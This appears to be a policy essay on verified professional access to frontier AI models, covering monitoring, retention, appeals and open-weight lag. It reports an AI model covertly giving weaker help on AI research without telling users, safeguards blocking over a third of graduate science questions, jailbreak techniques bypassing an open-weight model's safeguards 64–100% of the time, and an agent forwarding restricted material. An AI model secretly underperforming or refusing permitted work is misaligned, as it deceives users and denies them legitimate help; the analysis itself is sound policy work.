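Reading a few conversations at random is also a poor way to catch misuse. If three of a scientist's 200 conversations are worrying, a reviewer who reads a random 5% has about a 14% chance of seeing any of them. Automated flags can direct the reviewer to conversations that are more useful to read. Several people told Carter and Butchello that even a simple check on the number or pattern of requests could help. For example, the reseller's relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days, a volume that would be hard to mistake for one scientist's use.

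### Early access for defenders

A head start is useful if defenders can use it to protect systems before attackers get similar abilities. The Linux embargo list enforces this condition by admitting only distributors with a record of releasing fixes promptly. AI developers could use a similar test and give priority to people who repair widely used software.

OpenAI has named some of the participants in its access programme for defenders. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) lists large banks and security companies among them. It also names four initial recipients of credits for smaller teams. One of these, Calif, reported the PHP2Shell flaw that August through an OpenAI programme.

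This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that special access made the difference, because Chainguard later found the same flaw overnight, though with a hint. A better test would compare teams with and without early access on how many flaws they find and, more importantly, how many they get fixed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended the idea in May 2026 to vetted developers and American government partners working on biological threats. Remedies for these threats usually take longer to develop than a software patch. A few months' head start might be enough to improve a diagnostic test, but rarely to produce a new vaccine.

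### Three professionals

The table applies these practices to three professionals. Entries in plain type come from existing company terms, and those in italics are untested inferences from the practices above.

| | Hospital toxicologist | Virologist | Penetration tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof required | *An account that the hospital arranged before the emergency* | Verified identity, institution and research purpose; *the safety committee's decision* | Evidence of the firm's competence; *the client's signed permission for this test* |
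| Help allowed | *Full guidance on effects, monitoring and treatment* | *Background and safety planning first, then detailed help within the approved study* | Authorised testing by the firm's own staff |
| Record kept | *The user, time, question and answer, without the patient's name* | *Conversations linked to the project and its end date* | Conversations, by default; *the systems covered and the dates of permission* |
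| Refused to everyone | *Help with harming someone or hiding a poisoning* | *Help with making a virus spread better among people* | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion |

### The toxicologist's emergency

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient and a container of imported pesticide. The toxicologist, who may have only minutes to decide, asks an AI assistant what the product does to the body, what treatment to give and how long to monitor the patient.

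No developer can properly verify a doctor and a hospital in that time. Anthropic aims to complete its fastest review for security professionals in two days. The hospital therefore needs to enrol its staff beforehand, much as it arranges access to TOXBASE. It could apply to OpenAI's biology programme, which can approve access for purposes including clinical and public-health work.

Some doctors will still be missing from the list, such as a temporary doctor on a first night shift. Many hospitals let clinicians override restrictions on patient records in an emergency and explain why afterwards. An enrolled hospital could have a similar override for the assistant, with a review the next day. The override should work only through the hospital's own system, so that a stranger cannot use it by claiming to have a dying patient.

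A doctor at a small clinic may have no enrolled employer. The assistant has no quick way to tell whether the person is a doctor, and refusing to help could lead to a death. Advice on treating a patient is usually of little use to a poisoner, so the assistant can give anyone the urgent first steps, explain how to reach the local poisons service, ask what happened and when, and describe the signs to watch for and the recognised treatment. Poison centres already help unidentified callers in much the same way.

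An AI assistant can help a doctor treat a poisoned patient without ranking poisons by how deadly or hard to detect they are, because the doctor does not need those rankings to treat that patient. Some facts, such as how quickly symptoms appear, help both doctors and poisoners. In an apparent emergency, the assistant should lean towards giving them, since reference books and open databases already contain much of this information.

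A fallback to a weaker model, like the one Fable 5 used for toxicology, could provide this safe default if the doctor can see which model answered and the weaker model does not also refuse. In a severe case the doctor should still call a poisons specialist, because an assistant can be wrong. Poison centres could test this safely by asking the assistant about past cases and having their own specialists mark the answers.

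### The virologist's study of host range

A virologist might want to learn which animals a newly discovered bat virus could infect, so that vets know which species to test. The work may raise few concerns if it involves only natural samples, but if the virologist plans to alter the virus, the study could produce one of the seven outcomes listed in the American policy on dangerous research, which include a change in the species a virus infects.

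According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the institution must then produce a plan to reduce the risks, as part of its review, before the project goes to the national review body. An AI developer could ask for the review decisions instead of trying to judge the virology on its own.

The virologist wants help planning the study before the committee has a plan to approve, so the assistant could offer help in two stages. Before the decision, it could summarise published research, analyse field data, help with the safety plan and suggest designs that avoid altering the virus. It would help with detailed design and analysis only if the committee approved the study, and only for the named virus and experiments.

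Not every virologist has such a committee. The American ban applies to federally funded work, and other countries have their own rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that no binding system exists for verifying who gets access to AI models. A private laboratory could pay for an independent review, but an AI developer would still have to decide which reviewers to trust. A developer that accepted only American reviewers would shut out many of the scientists who study new viruses where they emerge.

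Some restrictions would remain even after institutional review. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause some researchers considerable difficulty. Under *BioTIER*'s recommendations, even an approved virologist could not get the most hazardous content.

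### The tester's permission

A shipping company hires a small security firm to try to break into its network. To use Claude for this, the firm needs Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts any one of several credentials from a testing firm, including full FIRST membership, a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it meets all of these conditions:

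- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months.

Anthropic now aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, up from the seven business days it quoted earlier, but high demand is causing delays. A firm then needs separate approval to serve clients, which takes about another week. A firm that applies only after winning a contract could therefore wait about three weeks, even without delays.

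These credentials help show that the firm exists and knows its trade, but they are weaker evidence that it is honest. Anthropic's misuse report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had attacked.

Whether the shipping company has agreed to the test matters more. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The evidence it lists for outside firms is about the firm rather than its clients' consent, although Red Team Access covers only authorised testing.

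A separate grant for each client could close this gap. The client would sign a document listing its systems and the dates of the test, and prove that it controls its web address by placing a code there. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already use this kind of check. The assistant would then refuse to attack anything outside the list.

This would not settle every case. Some of the client's systems may run on another company's computers, and testers often discover systems the client had forgotten. The testers would have to stop and ask the client to add each one. This would slow the test, but careful testers should do it anyway. The client should also agree to let the AI developer keep records of the test.

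Some requests would remain off limits even with the client's permission. At every level of access, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. To test whether the shipping company's booking site could survive one, the firm would have to use other tools.

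## Professional practices that would fail with AI assistants

Several of these professions' oldest practices work badly for AI assistants, and some do not work at all, because an assistant writes its answer while the user waits and the user can then copy it anywhere. A journal editor, by contrast, judges a text that stays the same until its authors revise it, and a laboratory inspector counts vials that stay in a freezer.

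### Manuscript review without a manuscript

The journal *Nature* has said it receives about 200 manuscripts a week, or roughly 10,400 a year. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, ChatGPT received as many messages in half a second as *Nature* receives manuscripts in a year.

Software would have to do nearly all the sorting, and the messages left for experts would still overwhelm them. If it passed on only one ChatGPT message in 100,000, specialists would receive 25,000 a day. At half an hour per message, reviewing them would take about 1,560 specialists working eight hours each. Journal referees can take weeks over one paper, but even a half-hour review would be too slow for a doctor using an assistant, who expects a reply in seconds.

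Even unlimited staff would not solve the problem, because a conversation is never finished. An editor sees a study's aim, methods and results together, but a developer may see a question about a protein on Monday and one about growing cells on Thursday, perhaps from different accounts. Neither question has to look worrying. A reviewer who applied the American Society for Microbiology's screening questions to each answer separately could miss a project that becomes hazardous only when someone combines the answers.

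Review is much more practical once the developer has pieced together a whole project from separate messages. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company found about 35 distinct, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. If that month was typical, a small panel of specialists could manage the yearly total of about 420 projects. But by the time a project is pieced together, the assistant may have answered many of the questions. Anthropic also could not be certain whether the users intended harm, even with far more context than a single message provides.

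### Redaction when a model can fill the gap

The plan to redact the H5N1 papers assumed that rebuilding the missing details would take a lot of skilled work. That assumption often no longer holds for software. A patch resembles a redacted paper, because it contains the repaired code but no instructions for attacking the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether a model could supply those instructions. They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws and compromised six recent releases. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

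Withheld details are harder to reconstruct this way in biology than in computer security. A model can run attack code, see whether it works, and correct it within minutes. Someone who guesses a missing mutation needs a laboratory to test the guess because, as Feldman and colleagues argue, software cannot reliably do so. Withholding measured results, such as the H5N1 mutations, therefore probably still gives some protection, but withholding reasoning or a routine step gives very little because a capable model can often supply it.

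An assistant that redacts its own answers also cannot tell what the user already has from a textbook, a colleague or another company's model, so an answer with one dangerous detail removed could still contain the only piece the user lacked. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model avoids some of this problem because it does not cut individual sentences, but it can still fail if the weaker model can supply the missing piece.

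### Nothing to lock up

A select agent licence works because the government can inspect a freezer, seal it and prosecute someone who keeps an unregistered one. Nobody can inspect or seal an AI assistant's answers in this way. A law against possessing hazardous answers would be very hard to enforce, and it would also cover many of the books toxicologists own. The closest equivalent to the freezer is the model itself, because a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and decide who uses them. The developer permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights.

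Some control over materials remains possible because information alone cannot infect anyone. A scientist who designs a protein or a virus with an assistant's help normally needs physical DNA to make it, and laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders can catch a hazard even if the customer's AI model had no safeguards or the customer lied to it. An order takes days to make and ship, so the company has time to telephone the customer and ask what the DNA is for, which an AI company could hardly do for every question about a virus.

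The need for a laboratory adds another check. Feldman and colleagues point out that most biological design tools have little practical effect until someone tests the designs, which usually requires an employer or a formal collaboration. The laboratory's safety staff may notice work that an AI company could not see.

But DNA screening only partly replaces the licence. Gounder counts screening among the gaps that Anthropic's five biology cases exposed. Microsoft's study of redesigned toxins also showed that AI tools can weaken screening until somebody updates it, so an AI company's safeguards and the DNA company's are not fully independent. Screening also helps only with projects that involve ordering DNA, so it does nothing about toxic chemicals. A computer attack has no equivalent stage, because the code is both the information and the weapon.

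### Vouching for a person and getting an account

Members of a closed security group vouch for people they have met, but an AI developer deals with an account and may not know who is typing. Willing (2026), in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, describes almost no identity infrastructure around the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts at misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, and that these attempts are difficult to detect without monitoring. If an employee has earned looser safeguards, a thief who logs in to that employee's account gets them too.

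Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital security analyst with verified access asks an agent to study a suspicious program overnight. The agent divides the job among other agents, saves its notes in a shared folder and emails a summary to a contractor. If the original warning was labelled TLP:RED, which bars recipients from sharing it further, the agent has broken that rule, even though no colleague would call the analyst careless. The people who vouched for the analyst did not know how the agent would behave.

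OpenAI's ban on sharing GPT-Rosalind with outsiders also covers access through an agent, but people can still forward the agent's reports like any other document. Developers could reduce the risk by treating each agent more like licensed equipment than a trusted colleague, and giving it its own login limited to one task and one set of recipients.

Losing one's reputation is also a weaker punishment for users of AI assistants. A security researcher expelled from a closed group may lose contacts that took ten years to build, but the life-science platform that Anthropic banned was back within days.

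### Embargoes with no fix and many finders

An embargo works only if the fix is worth waiting for and few people know about the flaw. AI models undermine the second condition because they can find the same flaw for anyone who asks them to search the program. If one customer finds a flaw in a popular program and reports it properly, another may find it that evening, much as Chainguard's staff did with PHP. The second customer never agreed to an embargo and so isn't bound by one. The AI developer might notice the coincidence, but only if its reviewers were reading about unfixed flaws in other companies' products, which the developer would then have to keep secret.

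The Firefox experiment suggests that software makers should deliver a fix to users as soon as possible after it becomes visible. Many biological hazards have no fix. If an AI developer held back answers about a virus until a vaccine existed, it might never release them, and the embargo would amount to a ban.

### Confidential patients and compulsory records

Doctors and lawyers owe secrecy to the people they serve and usually keep the records themselves, but AI developers want a copy of the conversations people have with their assistants. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks and espionage campaigns become visible only across many requests. By default, employees cannot read the conversations,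 but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Business customers, particularly those in regulated industries, objected. They told Anthropic that adding another company to hold their data meant notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. They wanted their own staff, who already had the training and clearance, to review anything suspicious.

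Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-held storage that it also plans to use in its security programme. The customer holds the encryption keys and receives the warnings from Anthropic's software, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

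Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement under pressure from customers, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but did not remove it for everyone. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5.2. Eligible organisations could temporarily use the model without retention for their own internal work, though Anthropic could withdraw that option. The classifiers that check requests as they arrive still applied to everyone.

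This arrangement works for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it fails when the customer is a front company, because the company receives the warnings about itself. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases worked at state-supported institutions, which might not have acted on such a warning. The most serious flags could also be sent to an outside reviewer. American courts sometimes appoint an independent lawyer to sort through seized files that may contain privileged material, and a similar reviewer could examine a hospital's flagged conversations without passing patients' details to the AI company.

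Small practices may have fewer options, since a psychiatrist who works alone is unlikely to have a cloud account with its own encryption keys, or staff to review warnings. Anthropic lets organisations with a no-retention agreement keep using its older models under that agreement. For many questions, such as how a sedative interacts with another drug, a clinician can also leave out details that identify the patient.

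### Independent and foreign researchers

Applicants without an employer get less access through the verification programmes. Anthropic offers individuals only the lowest of its three levels of cybersecurity access. OpenAI limits its special access programme for the life sciences to selected institutions that have service agreements with it.

Feldman and colleagues defend this kind of restriction for biological design tools. They see little reason for someone who has no institution and is not doing advanced biology to have independent access to a tool that could design a pandemic virus. Their argument is persuasive for such tools but not for computer security, where people working alone have long found and reported serious flaws.

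Scientists outside the United States face a different obstacle, because OpenAI's special plan for academic laboratories covers only American universities. A virologist in Nairobi would need an employer that has a business agreement with OpenAI. The professions have often given access more widely, and both TOXBASE and GISAID have many users in poorer countries.

Governments can also exclude people by nationality. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. A US export control directive had required the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and that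 the government lifted it about three weeks later. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. American rules on pathogens are narrower than the June order was. They bar citizens of a few listed countries, except US permanent residents, so most foreign scientists can get approval to handle anthrax in a registered American laboratory. While the order was in force, these scientists could not lawfully have asked Fable 5 about anthrax or any other subject.

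### Companies as licensing bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules for verified access, judge the applications and handle the complaints. Customers who disagree with a decision have fewer options than scientists rejected by the select agent programme, who can appeal. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in the notice or contact its support staff. Neither company's guidance mentions external review.

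Anthropic also runs a scheme that gives scientists free credits for using its models. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and the rules make the decisions "final and binding". That rule is normal for a prize but would be a poor one for a service that a hospital's security team depends on.

The sharpest complaints so far came from AI researchers. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's launch documents that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the limit strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected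 that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within about a day it apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. This dealt with the secrecy, which was the easiest part to fix because a researcher who knows about a restriction can use another tool. It did not answer Howard's objection. A journal editor can ask a referee who is competing with the author to step aside, but an AI company cannot step aside from running its own model, so someone outside the company would have to hear a researcher's appeal.

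Scientists had a more ordinary complaint, which was that safeguards blocked their questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a weaker model answered the questions that its safeguards blocked. The score fell to 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the exam. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the same change lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A developer that watched only the overall score would hardly have noticed the burden on scientists.

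Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would not help people using AI to study cancer. Anthropic replied to biologists in August with the revised classifier and a commitment to give professionals vetted access. The test results predate that revision, and many of the blocked questions would probably get through now. But in the meantime, biologists could appeal only to the company that had blocked them.

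An outside panel could hear such cases if it had members cleared to see the company's reasons and a deadline of a few weeks. It should probably not be able to switch off a safeguard while it deliberates, because wrongly approving a user could do more harm in that time than wrongly refusing one. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent appeals body for restricted virus data, and it would be odd to protect scientists less when they ask an AI assistant about the data than when they download it.

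### How far behind open-weight models are

All of these drawbacks are harder to justify if an attacker can soon download an equally capable model. Researchers usually estimate the delay by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of overall ability. The research group Epoch AI used its own index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, looked at computer security alone. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 tests.

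| What the estimate covers | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability on 3 December 2026, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days | Raschka |
| The same, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Overall ability, average over the early months of 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security, best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Earlier analysis, tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
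| Earlier analysis, tests with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer delay on private tests suggests that public tests somewhat overstate how good open-weight models are, perhaps because the models were trained on similar questions. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, but notes that the companies may have had equally good models earlier. For both reasons, the true gap could be wider than 93 days. None of the estimates covers dangerous biology separately, although developers impose the strictest limits there.

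### Time for defenders or a burden on honest users

The argument that restricting access gives defenders time rests mainly on evidence from computer security. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3 was then released, and in the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against protected Claude models.

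Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so benefits from this reading. Still, finding 10,000 flaws is a lot of useful work. Its value depends on how many of the flaws people fixed, and organisations typically take about three months to patch even a flaw that attackers are exploiting. A delay of 93 days would leave almost no time for writing patches, even if defenders found every flaw on the first day. Barry's estimate of six to seven months would leave three or four months for finding flaws and writing patches.

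Those months would be too short to develop a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, longer than any delay in the table. Even a software fix can take nearly as long when many companies need it. Microsoft and the DNA companies spent about ten months developing and rolling out the fix for the redesigned toxins. In biology, a delay of a few months therefore helps mainly when someone has already started work on the defence.

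The opposing view is that a patient attacker waits, while honest professionals put up with refusals, paperwork and stored conversations. A virologist whom Fable blocks can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no developer has a record of what they ask. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities help defenders as well as attackers, and defenders can download and use it without anyone's approval.

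When a new model is well ahead, blocking a dangerous skill denies attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model has the same skill, the block does little to stop them but hinders honest users as much as before. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's overall level when its weights came out on 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. An overall score does not show that Kimi is as good at virology, so this alone does not justify lifting the restrictions. But it is a good reason to test Kimi's virology skill, and to give each restriction a date by which the developer must either justify it again or relax it.
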